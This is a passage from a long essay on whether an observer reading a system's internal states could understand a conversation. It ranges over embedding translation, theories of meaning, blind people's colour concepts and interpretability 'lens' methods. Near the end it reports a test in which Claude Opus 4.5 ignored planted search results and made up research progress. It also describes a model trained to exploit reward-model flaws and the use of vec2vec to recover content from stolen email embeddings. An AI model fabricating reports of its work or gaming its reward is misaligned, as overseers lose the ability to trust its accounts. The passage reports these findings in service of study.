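- A second program, which tries to tell translated lists from genuine ones, should fail.
- Translating a list into the other code and back again should give roughly the original.
- Passages that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards, and by about as much.

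The researchers trained vec2vec on embeddings of a million short passages from each model, with no passage in both sets. To test it, they had it translate one model's embedding of a new passage, then checked whether the result was closer to the other model's embedding of that passage than to any of its embeddings of 8,191 others. Between models with different underlying designs, it was right at least 82 per cent of the time, and nearly always for some pairs. Comparing the embeddings without translating them almost never matched the right passage. In one pair, removing either the condition about similar passages or the one about translating back reduced the success rate from 91 per cent to zero.

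This is a far bigger puzzle than the 36 readings, and vec2vec solves it without looking in any boxes. It avoids Newman's objection because similarity between lists is a definite relation that both codes share. The third condition works because some passages are much more similar to each other than others are, and the pattern of similarities is largely the same in both models. It would be useless if all passages were equally similar to one another, as the ball, key and coin were in the talk.

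The amount of data matters a good deal. In the same pair, the success rate was 1 per cent with only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models, and 81 per cent with 50,000. So the observer might make no visible progress for a long time and then make quite a lot.

Vec2vec finds a translation, which becomes an interpretation only because the thief can read English and knows which English passages go with the second model's lists. To take this step with emails from the energy company Enron, Jha and colleagues translated the emails' embeddings and fed them to an existing program that turns embeddings back into text. For some pairs of models, the output revealed something about as many as 80 per cent of the emails, according to another language model used as a judge. For instance, an email about an expense report that was ready for approval produced text about an "upcoming expense statement".

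The observer of the Finnish conversation could try the same thing with records from a system that talks about similar matters in English. If the states of the two systems had enough structure in common, 4417 might match whatever state the English system has for trains. Bender and Koller considered machine translation that learns without paired sentences, and said that if it became accurate enough, it would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The program may not need to understand what it translates, but an observer who reads English could use the translation to understand what was said.

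These results should be read with caution. The thief already knew that the stolen embeddings came from English text. The embeddings represented whole passages, not what a system holds in memory from one word to the next. On medical records, which were unlike the training passages, the success rate between models of different designs ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. An observer would need a way to recognise the best result without an answer key.

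### Whether separately trained models share a geometry

Matching the Finnish system with an English one helps only an observer who has an English system. Matching words directly with things would be more impressive. Bender and Koller imagine a learner that gets any amount of English text and a huge number of photographs, with nothing to show which sentences go with which pictures. They think it would obviously be unfair to ask this learner how many dogs in a photograph are jumping.

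It would be less obviously unfair if text and photographs led to the same structure. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve, even when one model learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. An image model would then place pictures of dogs near pictures of wolves, much as a text model places the word "dog" near "wolf". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence of this kind from text, speech, images and brain recordings. It describes a hypothetical "Statistician Octopus" and concludes that text contains enough structure to approximate grounding in the senses.

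*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of this evidence came from the way researchers measured similarity. Larger models produce longer lists of numbers, and some measures give higher scores to longer lists even when the two models have nothing in common. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to be better when there are more layers to choose from.

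They correct for chance by shuffling the items in one model, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and recomputing the score. They set a threshold *t* that nearly all the shuffled scores fall below, and count only the part of the true score above it. If the true score is *s* and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), or zero if *s* is below *t*.

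They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with their captions. Before the correction, one widely used measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45. But a measure of shared neighbours hardly changed, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. This measure takes the ten items nearest to each item in one model and counts how many are also among the nearest ten in the other. By chance, about one in a hundred would be. So more capable language models match vision models more closely in which items are near each other, but Gröger and colleagues found no such match in how far apart the items are. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis and doesn't refute it.

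In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the agreement extends beyond near neighbours. They link all the items in each model into a single network with the smallest possible total length, then compare which pairs the two models link. After the same correction, agreement is still well above chance and generally grows as the models improve, but it weakens when the lengths of the links have to match too. An observer might therefore hope to recover a rough map of which things go together, at long range as well as short, but shouldn't rely on the distances in it.

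Kim argues that the world best explains why these models agree, because it is the only thing they have in common. That seems too quick, because people wrote the captions and took the photographs, and they tend to photograph the same things they write about. The models might agree partly because both have learned what people find interesting. This matters little for the observer, since a conversation is also about what people find interesting, but the agreement might be weaker for a subject that people photograph and write about differently.

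A bigger problem for the observer is that these comparisons start with images and captions that somebody has already paired. They show that the two structures are alike once each picture is matched with its caption, but they don't show that anybody could find the right caption from the structures alone. Vec2vec works without such pairs, but its successes are mostly between models of text. When Jha and colleagues tried it with CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, they still gave CLIP only text to embed, and the results were much worse. Translating into CLIP's code succeeded at best 35 per cent of the time, and for some models hardly ever. An observer trying to get from Finnish words to pictures of trains would probably do better with a few labelled photographs to start from.

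## What understanding a conversation requires of the observer

Suppose the photographs are enough for the observer to compile a notebook that correctly pairs every Finnish sentence in the record with a sentence in another language. Whether the observer then understands the conversation depends largely on which language that is.

### Translation and interpretation

Davidson pointed out that someone can know that one sentence translates another without knowing what either means. The Finnish "Juna on myöhässä" and the Hungarian "A vonat késik" both mean "The train is late." Someone who speaks neither language could learn from a reliable friend that the two sentences have the same meaning and still not know that either is about a train.

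In *What Is the Role of a Truth Theory in a Meaning Theory?*, Ludwig imagines someone who has a correct theory of Welsh written in Italian. This person may know that the theory is correct, but can't use it to interpret Welsh without knowing Italian. The observer's table of codes and Finnish words has the same limitation, however complete it is.

A notebook in English might not be enough if it only pairs words. Ludwig invents a small language in which "a" stands for Alfred and "R" for "is round". Somebody who knows this doesn't yet know whether "Ra" means that Alfred is round or that he isn't, because putting the name second might mark a denial. Finnish has a milder version of the problem. "Koira puri miestä" and "Miestä puri koira" both mean that a dog bit a man, because the ending of "miestä" shows that the man was bitten. An observer who looked up each word and relied on English word order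 would think the second sentence meant that a man bit a dog. An observer could make the same mistake with a labelled display that gives only a list of words.

### Foster's objection

Davidson's theory of truth includes rules for combining words, so it gives "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" different truth conditions. A notebook based on such a theory would contain entries like this: "Juna on myöhässä" is true if and only if the train is late.

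In 1976, the philosopher John Foster objected that somebody could know a correct theory of this kind and still not understand the language, because they might not know that the theory gave the meanings of the sentences. Somebody can know that a barometer falls if and only if a storm is coming without thinking that the falling needle means "A storm is coming" in any language. Calling the Finnish sentence true implies that it means something, but an entry can be correct without giving that meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green". This entry is correct, because snow is white and grass is green, but it doesn't help anyone understand the German.

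Davidson had two answers to this example. First, the theory has to cover the whole language, so an interpreter who takes "Schnee" to mean grass will misunderstand people who point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee!" Second, the entries must hold as laws, so they must also be true in circumstances that haven't come about. If snow were grey and grass were still green, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false, but the entry implies it would be true.

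But neither answer removes subtler entries, such as '"Juna on myöhässä" is true if and only if the train is late and every horse is a horse.' Every horse is a horse whatever happens, so no circumstance could show this entry to be incorrect. Yet people who say that the train is late aren't talking about horses. Ludwig notes that anyone allowed to use ordinary logic can derive such entries from good ones.

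Davidson replied to Foster that an interpreter needs to know what the theory states, and also that a theory meeting Davidson's requirements states it. According to Ludwig, this further knowledge must include knowing that each basic entry explains a Finnish expression with an English one that means the same, and understanding the English. The observer also needs a procedure for working out whole sentences from the basic entries alone, so that the irrelevant material about horses is left out. An observer who knows all this can replace "is true if and only if" with "means that".

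Soames (1992) doubts this reply. He agrees that a theory should count as a theory of meaning if it tells people enough to understand a language, but he finds it hard to see how a theory of truth could do that. In *Truth and Meaning*, he adds that later attempts to rescue Davidson's idea also fail, and that understanding a language takes more knowledge than Davidson's kind of theory provides.

Much of this dispute is about whether Davidson could explain meaning in terms of truth. The observer isn't trying to explain meaning, so they can use the concept freely. Foster's objection still shows that having a correct notebook isn't enough for understanding. Someone who found the notebook on a train might think it listed the conditions that set off a railway alarm. An observer who had compiled it by trying out readings would be very unlikely to make that mistake.

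### Knowledge or ability

A six-year-old Finn can understand "Juna on myöhässä" without knowing anything about theories of truth. Ludwig allows for this, since he claims only that the structure of such a theory mirrors that of a speaker's abilities. This raises the question of whether understanding is simply an ability.

In sections 143 to 155 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein discusses pupils who are learning to continue a series of numbers. In one case, A writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B tries to find the rule, until B suddenly says that he can go on. Perhaps the formula *n*² + *n* − 1 occurred to him, or he noticed that the gaps were 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he only felt that it was easy and wrote 41. Wittgenstein denies that any of these events is the understanding itself. The formula could occur to B without his knowing what to do with it. Wittgenstein relates understanding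 to being able to do something, and calls it the mastery of a technique. He also asks whether someone who can play chess has that ability all the time or only while making a move.

On this view, the observer's notebook entry for "myöhässä" is like B's formula. Having the entry amounts to understanding only if the observer can use it, and feeling that they have cracked the code doesn't guarantee that they can.

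Michael Dummett gave a more general argument in *What Is a Theory of Meaning?*, published in two parts in 1975 and 1976. As with Harnad's dictionary, explanations of words in other words have to stop somewhere, and at that point a speaker's knowledge must be implicit. Dummett thought it made no sense to say that someone had implicit knowledge unless something they did could reveal it. But he later denied that speaking a language was only a knack, like swimming, because people who can't swim still know what swimming is and can try to do it, while people who have never learned any Spanish wouldn't know what to try.

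Understanding a conversation is different from being able to take part in it. Searle's man can take part, since his replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what he is talking about. Suppose two observers have a recording of the exchange on the platform. One follows at normal speed and could join in. The other needs an hour and a notebook for each sentence and can't reply in time, but can still tell an English friend that the train is late, advise the traveller to wait, and notice if the system contradicts itself later.

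Understanding a conversation therefore doesn't seem to require the ability to join in. Many people can read Caesar with a dictionary but could not have held a conversation with him. The slow observer understands what the travellers and the system say, although the fast one has a better command of Finnish. Speed matters more when one remark depends on several others, because a slow observer may forget the earlier remarks before working out the later ones. A recording helps because the observer can go back.

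There is also an objection to making any ability essential to understanding. A patient who wakes during an operation, unable to move, may understand every word the surgeon says but be unable to act on it. A defender of Wittgenstein can reply that the patient still has the abilities and will be able to use them afterwards, perhaps by testifying. But then a person can understand something while nothing they do reveals it, which is close to calling understanding knowledge. For the observer, the two accounts differ less than they seem to, since someone who could never use the notebook would not count as understanding under either.

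### Whether understanding has a feel of its own

Searle came to think that understanding was closely tied to consciousness. In 2010 he described the Chinese room as showing that running a program isn't enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that his original argument doesn't directly support this shift. People who reject the link could say that a program might create understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any human language.

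If Searle is right, a machine observer might be unable to understand the conversation however good its notebook is. A human observer is already conscious, so the only question is whether they lack some particular experience. One candidate is the experience of understanding itself. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines a Frenchman and an Englishman listening to the news in French. Both hear the same sounds, but only the Frenchman understands them, and Strawson argues that this makes his experience different.

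Sceptics accept that the experiences differ but explain the difference in other ways. The Frenchman hears separate words where the Englishman hears a stream of noise, and the news may call up images or make him anxious. Terence Horgan and John Tienson try to avoid this objection by using sentences with two meanings. The Finnish "Kuusi palaa", for example, can mean "The spruce is on fire" or "Six pieces". A Finn can hear the same two words first one way and then the other, and the experience seems to change. But the sceptic can still say that one hearing comes with a mental picture of a burning tree.

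The observer probably doesn't need to know whether understanding has its own feel, because even if it does, the feeling doesn't reliably show whether someone has understood. The slow observer may never feel that they understand the Finnish words, yet can still report correctly that the train is late. Kircher presumably had a strong feeling of understanding when he misread a king's name as a passage about Osiris.

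### What blind people know about colour

Perhaps the observer needs experience of what the conversation is about. For example, an observer blind from birth might read a labelled display in braille while a customer complains that a scarf is too orange to go with her red coat and the system suggests burgundy.

John Locke would have doubted that this observer could understand the complaint. *Aligning sensations* quotes his 1690 story about a studious blind man who boasted that he now understood what "scarlet" meant, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. The psychologist Judy Kim (2019) describes another of Locke's examples, in which a blind person learns to call marigolds yellow but thinks the word refers to their texture. This mistake would be hard to detect in conversation, since the person would correctly say that marigolds are yellow.

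In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, Marmor (1978) asked three groups of 16 students to rank all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity. One group had been totally blind from birth or early infancy, one had lost their sight later, at about 15, and one could see. Marmor then used a statistical program to place the names on a flat map, with similar colours close together. In all three groups, the names formed a circle in roughly the order of the rainbow. The map for those blind from an early age differed mainly in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet.

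Some of these students had learned more than others. The group's map accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the sighted students' rankings, but only 44 per cent in those of the early blind. For individuals in the early-blind group, the figure ranged from 8 to 83 per cent. Ten of them said they hadn't used the rainbow or a colour wheel to help them. They had mostly learned about colour from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from discussions of how to dress for people who could see.

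Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had earlier tested six adults blind from birth and found only a warm cluster and a cool one, with almost no trace of a circle. Marmor suggests that six people may have been too few to show the range of what blind people know. Shepard and Cooper's later paper, *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), is even less encouraging about total blindness, since every totally blind person's rankings fell outside the range for people with normal colour vision. But colour-blind people produced the full circle when they ranked the names of colours, even though the circle collapsed between red and green when they ranked the colours themselves. They evidently knew more about how red and green are related than they could see.

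Similarity is only part of what people know about colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) also asked for reasons in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. Barratt (2021) describes their three experiments with 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. In the first, participants gave common colours for 54 kinds of object. Half the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour, and both were less confident about two books.

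In the second experiment, participants imagined finding unfamiliar objects on a remote island, including green gems that the islanders used for power. They then judged how likely the next object of each kind was to be the same colour. The groups gave similar answers, though nobody in either group could have seen such things. In the third, participants explained why objects have their colours, and the two groups again gave similar kinds of reason. For objects such as stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention, and a quarter said that the colour made the object easier to see. According to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), even a blind participant who thought polar bears were black had a sensible explanation, that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. (They do have black skin under the fur.)

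Locke's man with the marigolds would have had trouble with these questions. If he thought that yellow was a texture, he would have no reason to say that a stop sign's colour makes it easier to see. The banana result is a different kind of failure, probably caused by the reporting bias that Julian Michael describes. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, make a similar complaint about the typical colours of animals.

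Blind people can fill some of these gaps by reasoning. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colours would help one object do its job but not the other. Blind people's estimates correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. One sighted participant explained that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

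Hauptman and colleagues also gave the task to a version of GPT-4 trained only on text. Its estimates correlated at 0.5 with those of both groups. Text therefore contains a good deal of information about how colourful things are, though the researchers leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about colourfulness as people do.

Blind people make limited use of what they know about colour. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but none used colour to sort the items into groups. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early blind people share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, but feel it less strongly than sighted people.

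The blind observer in the shop would still understand the complaint quite well. The observer knows that orange and red are neighbours, that some neighbouring colours look bad together, and that the customer wants something that suits her coat. Marmor expects that if her early-blind students suddenly gained their sight, they couldn't point to the things that colour words apply to. That is a real gap in their grasp of the words, and the blind observer shares it. But a sighted observer who has only the record can't see the scarf either. The sighted observer can imagine the scarf and would know what to look for in the shop, but neither ability seems necessary for knowing that the customer finds it too orange.

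The participants in these studies had advantages that a record can't provide. They had talked with sighted people all their lives, and could ask them questions and accept their corrections. They also knew rubies, clothes and fruit by touch.

### Grades of understanding

People often mean different things when they say they understood a conversation. Suppose the traveller hears that the train is late and mutters "Kuinka yllättävää" ("How surprising"). An observer could understand this remark to different degrees, and each degree would need a different test.

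Knowing the topic is the least demanding level of understanding. An observer who sees the labels "train" and "late" knows the topic, but cannot yet tell whether somebody is reporting a delay, denying one or asking about one.

To know what was said, an observer needs the rules for combining words and often some knowledge of the setting. The observer has to work out that the traveller called the delay surprising, and which train was delayed. Ludwig illustrates this with the Welsh sentence "Rydw i yn darllen", which translates as "I am reading". The translation alone doesn't show that the sentence is about a different person depending on who says it. An observer who reads English will know this from how "I" works, but still has to find out who was speaking.

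Knowing what the traveller meant is harder, because the traveller probably isn't surprised. Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners work out what people mean from what they say by assuming that they are trying to make a sensible contribution. If the train is late every morning, sincere surprise would make little sense, so the traveller is being sarcastic. Somebody who had a perfect notebook but didn't know how often the train is late would report the opposite of what the traveller meant.

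Even an observer who recognises that a traveller's remark is sarcastic may not know why the traveller made it. The traveller may want a refund, or may be making friendly conversation with the next person in the queue. The record contains the system's states but not the traveller's, so the observer would have to infer the reason from whatever the traveller said next.

The display could give the observer an advantage over people on the platform in interpreting the system's own remarks. Stokhof, in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, considers a perpetual liar who keeps what they say completely separate from what they do, and concludes that nobody could find them out. But somebody who could read the liar's working memory might. If "cancelled" appeared in the display just before the system said that the train was late, the observer would have reason to suspect that it was hiding something.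 The suspicion could be wrong, since the system might have considered a cancellation and ruled it out.

An observer can also reach the harder grades of understanding without the easier ones. A visitor who knows no Finnish and sees a man shouting at a ticket clerk under a board full of delays can tell roughly why he is shouting without understanding a word. The observer with the notebook is more likely to have the opposite problem of knowing exactly what the man said but not whether he was joking.

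## What readers of language models' working states recover

The codes in the observer's record are invented, but researchers can now label a real system's working states with words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced one method for doing this, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. It is probably the closest real equivalent of the labelled display. Gurnee and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they studied. They could already follow the conversations whose states they read, so their task was easier than the observer's. Their experiments still give a fair idea of what such labels show about a conversation and what they leave out.

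### How a state gets its label

The lens estimates what the residual stream, the list of numbers that a model's layers share, would tend to make the model say. For each layer, this takes four steps:

1. Choose a position in a text. Calculate how much a tiny change in each number at this layer would change each number in the last layer, at that position and at every later one. Mathematicians call the resulting table of rates of change a Jacobian.
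2. Do the same for other positions, in a thousand texts altogether, and average the tables. Call the average *J*.
3. To read a new state *h*, multiply it by *J*. This gives a rough estimate of what *h* contributes to the last layer, now or later in the text.
4. Apply the model's own final step, *W*, which turns a last-layer list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the labels.

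In symbols, the scores are *W* norm(*Jh*), where "norm" rescales the list to a standard size.

An example with invented numbers shows why the averaging matters. Suppose that pushing the state towards 4417 raises the score of "juna" by 0.3 in one conversation and by 0.1 in another. The score of "Helsinki" rises by 0.4 in the first conversation, where the traveller is going there, but falls by 0.4 in the second. The averages are 0.2 for "juna" and zero for "Helsinki", so the label is "juna". Gurnee and colleagues regard averaging as the key step because it separates the words a state generally makes the model ready to produce from those it promotes only in one context.

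An older method, the logit lens, skips the first three steps and applies *W* directly to *h*. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares the two methods on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26 of 34. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" was the top label from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

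Another method, the tuned lens, learns from examples which output usually follows a given state. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer and miss the steps leading to it. The observer also links states to words by watching which follows which, so these links may have the same fault. If 3308 usually precedes "myöhässä", it might stand for the train being late, or for a signal failure that usually makes it late. The researchers can do better because they have the whole model and can calculate what it would do if the state were slightly different. The observer has only a record, so can't do this.

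### The language of the labels

The lens labels a state with a word that the state tends to make the model output. The label is therefore a link from a state to outputs, though a more carefully measured one than the observer could collect. Somebody who knew no human language could carry out all four steps. If the model produced only Finnish, the label for 4417 would be "juna", which would help only an observer who already read Finnish.

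However, most large models have learned several languages, which could help the observer a great deal. Gurnee and colleagues asked a Claude model, in Chinese, for the opposite of "小" (small). It answered "大" (big), but in the middle layers the lens gave the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the state corresponding to these English words with the part for "long" and "longer", the model answered "长" (long). So the part of the state that the lens labelled in English helped produce the Chinese reply.

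If Finnish works the same way, an English-speaking observer might see "train" after "juna" without having to decipher anything, because the model learned both languages in training and would in effect have translated the word. The observer could then use the labels to learn Finnish, but would be learning from translations rather than working out the language from a record.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is more cautious about the English labels. In a commentary that Anthropic published with the paper, he suggests that English tokens may rank highest partly because their scores vary more. He also expects Chinese models to use a mixture of languages. When he and two students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with many Chinese tokens, some of the labels were Chinese phrases for "what does it mean", which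 an observer who knew only English could not have read. These phrases tended to appear after ambiguous sentences, such as a line that could be prose or the start of a poem.

### Steps that the system never mentions

The lens can show how a model reaches an answer even when the model doesn't write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it answered 49. At the last position in the prompt, the top label became 21 about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. A person would work out these numbers in the same order. English and Finnish use the same digits, so an observer who knew neither language could also read these labels, and might guess that the system had doubled something and then added seven.

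A label might be accurate even if what it describes plays no part in the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured how much of the state lay in the "spider" direction and how much in the "ant" direction, and swapped the two amounts. For example, a state with five units of "spider" and one of "ant" would now have one of "spider" and five of "ant", with everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

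Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 questions that depend on an unstated step. Swapping that step produced the matching answer in 70 per cent of trials with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" direction could contain a trace of "8", in which case swapping animals would also swap the numbers of legs, so they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the unstated step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model used the step to work out the answer.

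A single change could also affect answers to quite different questions. After the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. The sentence about a brother in Cleveland that Dennett's surgeons wrote into Tom's brain lacked roughly this kind of connection to his other beliefs. The range of answers affected gives the observer some reason to say that the model's state is about China and doesn't merely trigger the word.

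But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Swaps of countries were the most reliable, and swaps of number words did poorly. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the number swaps did poorly because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens's labels for them poorly match the states the model uses.

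### Spanish, French and what the display leaves out

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues changed the language that the labels gave for a conversation. They used eight passages whose language was obvious but which never named it. With one in Spanish, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's states while it read a question about the passage:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
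|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage, and the model still identified it. Results for the other passages were similar. Answers that named the language or depended on recalling facts about it changed on nearly every trial, while the model's ability to continue a passage or identify the odd sentence was largely unaffected.

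Before the swap, "Spanish" appeared among the labels about equally often in every task. An observer could have correctly concluded that the conversation was in Spanish, but not that this state kept the model writing in Spanish. The model also has the information in at least one other form, which it uses for writing and which the lens doesn't show.

If a label is missing, the observer can't conclude that the system lacks the information. When a model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no number appeared among the labels. When asked how many characters one line had, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions in the text. When asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at still more positions. Similarly, when a model had to predict the next word of a passage, it respected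 the tense, but "past" appeared among the labels only if the researchers had asked when the events took place.

The labels in use can also describe only a small part of the state. At any layer, this part accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much the numbers vary. *J-Space* warns against reading this as a tenth of the information, since variance doesn't translate directly into an amount of information. Gurnee and colleagues found that features outside this part mostly concerned syntax and other low-level bookkeeping.

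The small part of the model's states that the labels capture matters much more for some tasks than for others. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the part captured by the strongest labels across a wide range of layers, the model could answer almost none of the questions that depend on an unstated step. But it could still judge whether a review was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage almost as well as before.

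This makes the display better for following a conversation than for learning its language. It shows topics and conclusions but leaves out much of the detail an observer would need to compile a notebook of Finnish grammar. For example, the labels for "Koira puri miestä" might well be "dog", "bite" and "man", with nothing about the ending of "miestä" unless somebody asks about it.

### Labels for things that nobody said

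Some labels are about the system's own reactions. In one conversation, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol and said the pain was gone. When the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the labels at that point included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With an ordinary dose, they included "safe". The same model before its training as an assistant gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. An observer who had only the warning labels might think the user was worried about the dose, when the user was pleased.

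Other labels come from association. When a model had read only the word "shark" in a list of animals, the labels included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After the first few animals, they included nearly all of the 80 on the list, most of which the model hadn't read yet. Nanda describes something similar with names. When models read "Michael Jordan", they look up much of the information they store about him, including that he played basketball and had a connection with Chicago, before it is clear which fact the text will need. These labels could help an observer who had never heard of Jordan, but they could also wrongly suggest that a conversation about shoes was about Chicago.

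A model's working state can also contain the same concepts in every conversation. Gurnee and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to score well with "reward models", programs that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting flaws in their scoring. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its labels even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" An observer who saw only one conversation might take these labels to be part of the topic, but someone with records of many could notice that they were always there and look for an explanation in the system.

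To check that labels follow what the system is told to think about, Gurnee and colleagues had models copy an unrelated sentence, such as one about a crooked painting. When they also told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" and "lemon" appeared, though the model copied the sentence correctly. When they gave no such instruction, the concepts they were looking for almost never appeared. This is a useful control comparison, because the copied sentence is the same in both cases and so can't account for the difference. (Telling the models to ignore a concept also made it appear, though less often, as happens with people who try not to think of a white bear.)

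Labels for things that nobody said can be the most valuable part of the display. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to look up recent research on reading models' states. The tester returned invented search results alleging that Anthropic had closed its team for this research. In its reply, the model didn't mention the allegation and reported research progress that it had made up. The labels at the false search results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, meaning text planted to manipulate it. Nanda says this explanation wouldn't have occurred to him on a first reading of the exchange. An observer with the labels would have known something that a fluent speaker reading the transcript could easily miss.

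### The critics and the replication

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool. Each label has to be a single token, so a prompt injection appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. Some readouts make no sense. In roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all of them are noise, and the last few layers mainly show the word the model is about to output. Like the sparse auto-encoders that Chalmers assessed, the lens shows concepts without showing how they relate to each other.

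In their part of the commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long argue that a model's vocabulary is a poor guide to its concepts. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may be separate tokens though they mean the same thing, while "sheepdog" may have no token of its own. The model might also have one representation for a dog that acts and another for a dog that is acted on. If the lens labelled both "dog", an observer of "Koira puri miestä" couldn't tell from that label whether the dog bit or was bitten.

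They also distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream. They accept that the paper provides strong evidence for a set, meaning that a model can report some of its states and reason with them. They are less sure that these states form a single stream, in which each influences what comes next. Without a stream, an observer who saw "train" and "late" together couldn't safely read them as the thought that the train is late. The two words might belong to separate processes, as when somebody thinks about a train while noticing that it is getting late. The arithmetic is some evidence of a stream, because each result depends on the one before.

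Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who writes the newsletter *The Intrinsic Perspective*, is more critical. According to AXRLab, he objects that Gurnee and colleagues drop most requirements for a global workspace other than those that naturally go with being able to report something. He also points out that, by their own account, the simpler logit lens captures much of the same structure. He says he can't find the clear division into early, middle and late layers that the paper relies on when he uses Anthropic's code on open models.

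The first objection is about consciousness and hardly affects the observer, who needs accurate labels regardless of what their source is called. The second, if anything, helps the observer, since it means that a method that takes less compute would give the observer much of what they need. The third is a real difficulty. The middle layers give the most useful labels in the Claude models, but somebody reading a new system would have to find the right layers first, and it would be hard to tell good labels from noise without understanding the conversation.

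Nanda and his students tried to repeat several of the experiments on Qwen. They did find groups of layers, though less distinct than in Claude. Their other results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Recognising a misspelt word | Replicated |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying a sentence | Moderate success |
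| Changing what the model says it thought of | Weak effect in the right direction |
| Questions that depend on an unstated step | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the step |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Intermediate results in arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda suspects that Qwen could answer only easy questions, in which the unstated step and the answer were closely related, as France and Paris are, so swapping the country may have worked mainly because it also changed the city. Gurnee and colleagues had argued against this explanation for Claude, but it may be right for Qwen. Nanda also says that the failures with rhyme and arithmetic could be due to mistakes in his experiments or to Qwen being a weaker model.

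Nanda is persuaded that models have something like a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens usefully approximates it. He expects the lens to produce many false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. An observer could likewise use it to form guesses and test them against the rest of the conversation. Nobody has yet reproduced the arithmetic result on a model from another company, so it would be unwise to assume that every system's steps are as easy to read as those of Opus 4.5.

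### Readers that answer in sentences

Several groups have built readers that produce sentences, which would be more useful than separate words such as "train" and "late". Gurnee and colleagues describe three approaches. One inserts a state into a prompt and has the model put it into words. Another trains a second model to answer questions about states. A third, the natural-language autoencoder, turns a state into text and then tries to rebuild the state from that text alone.

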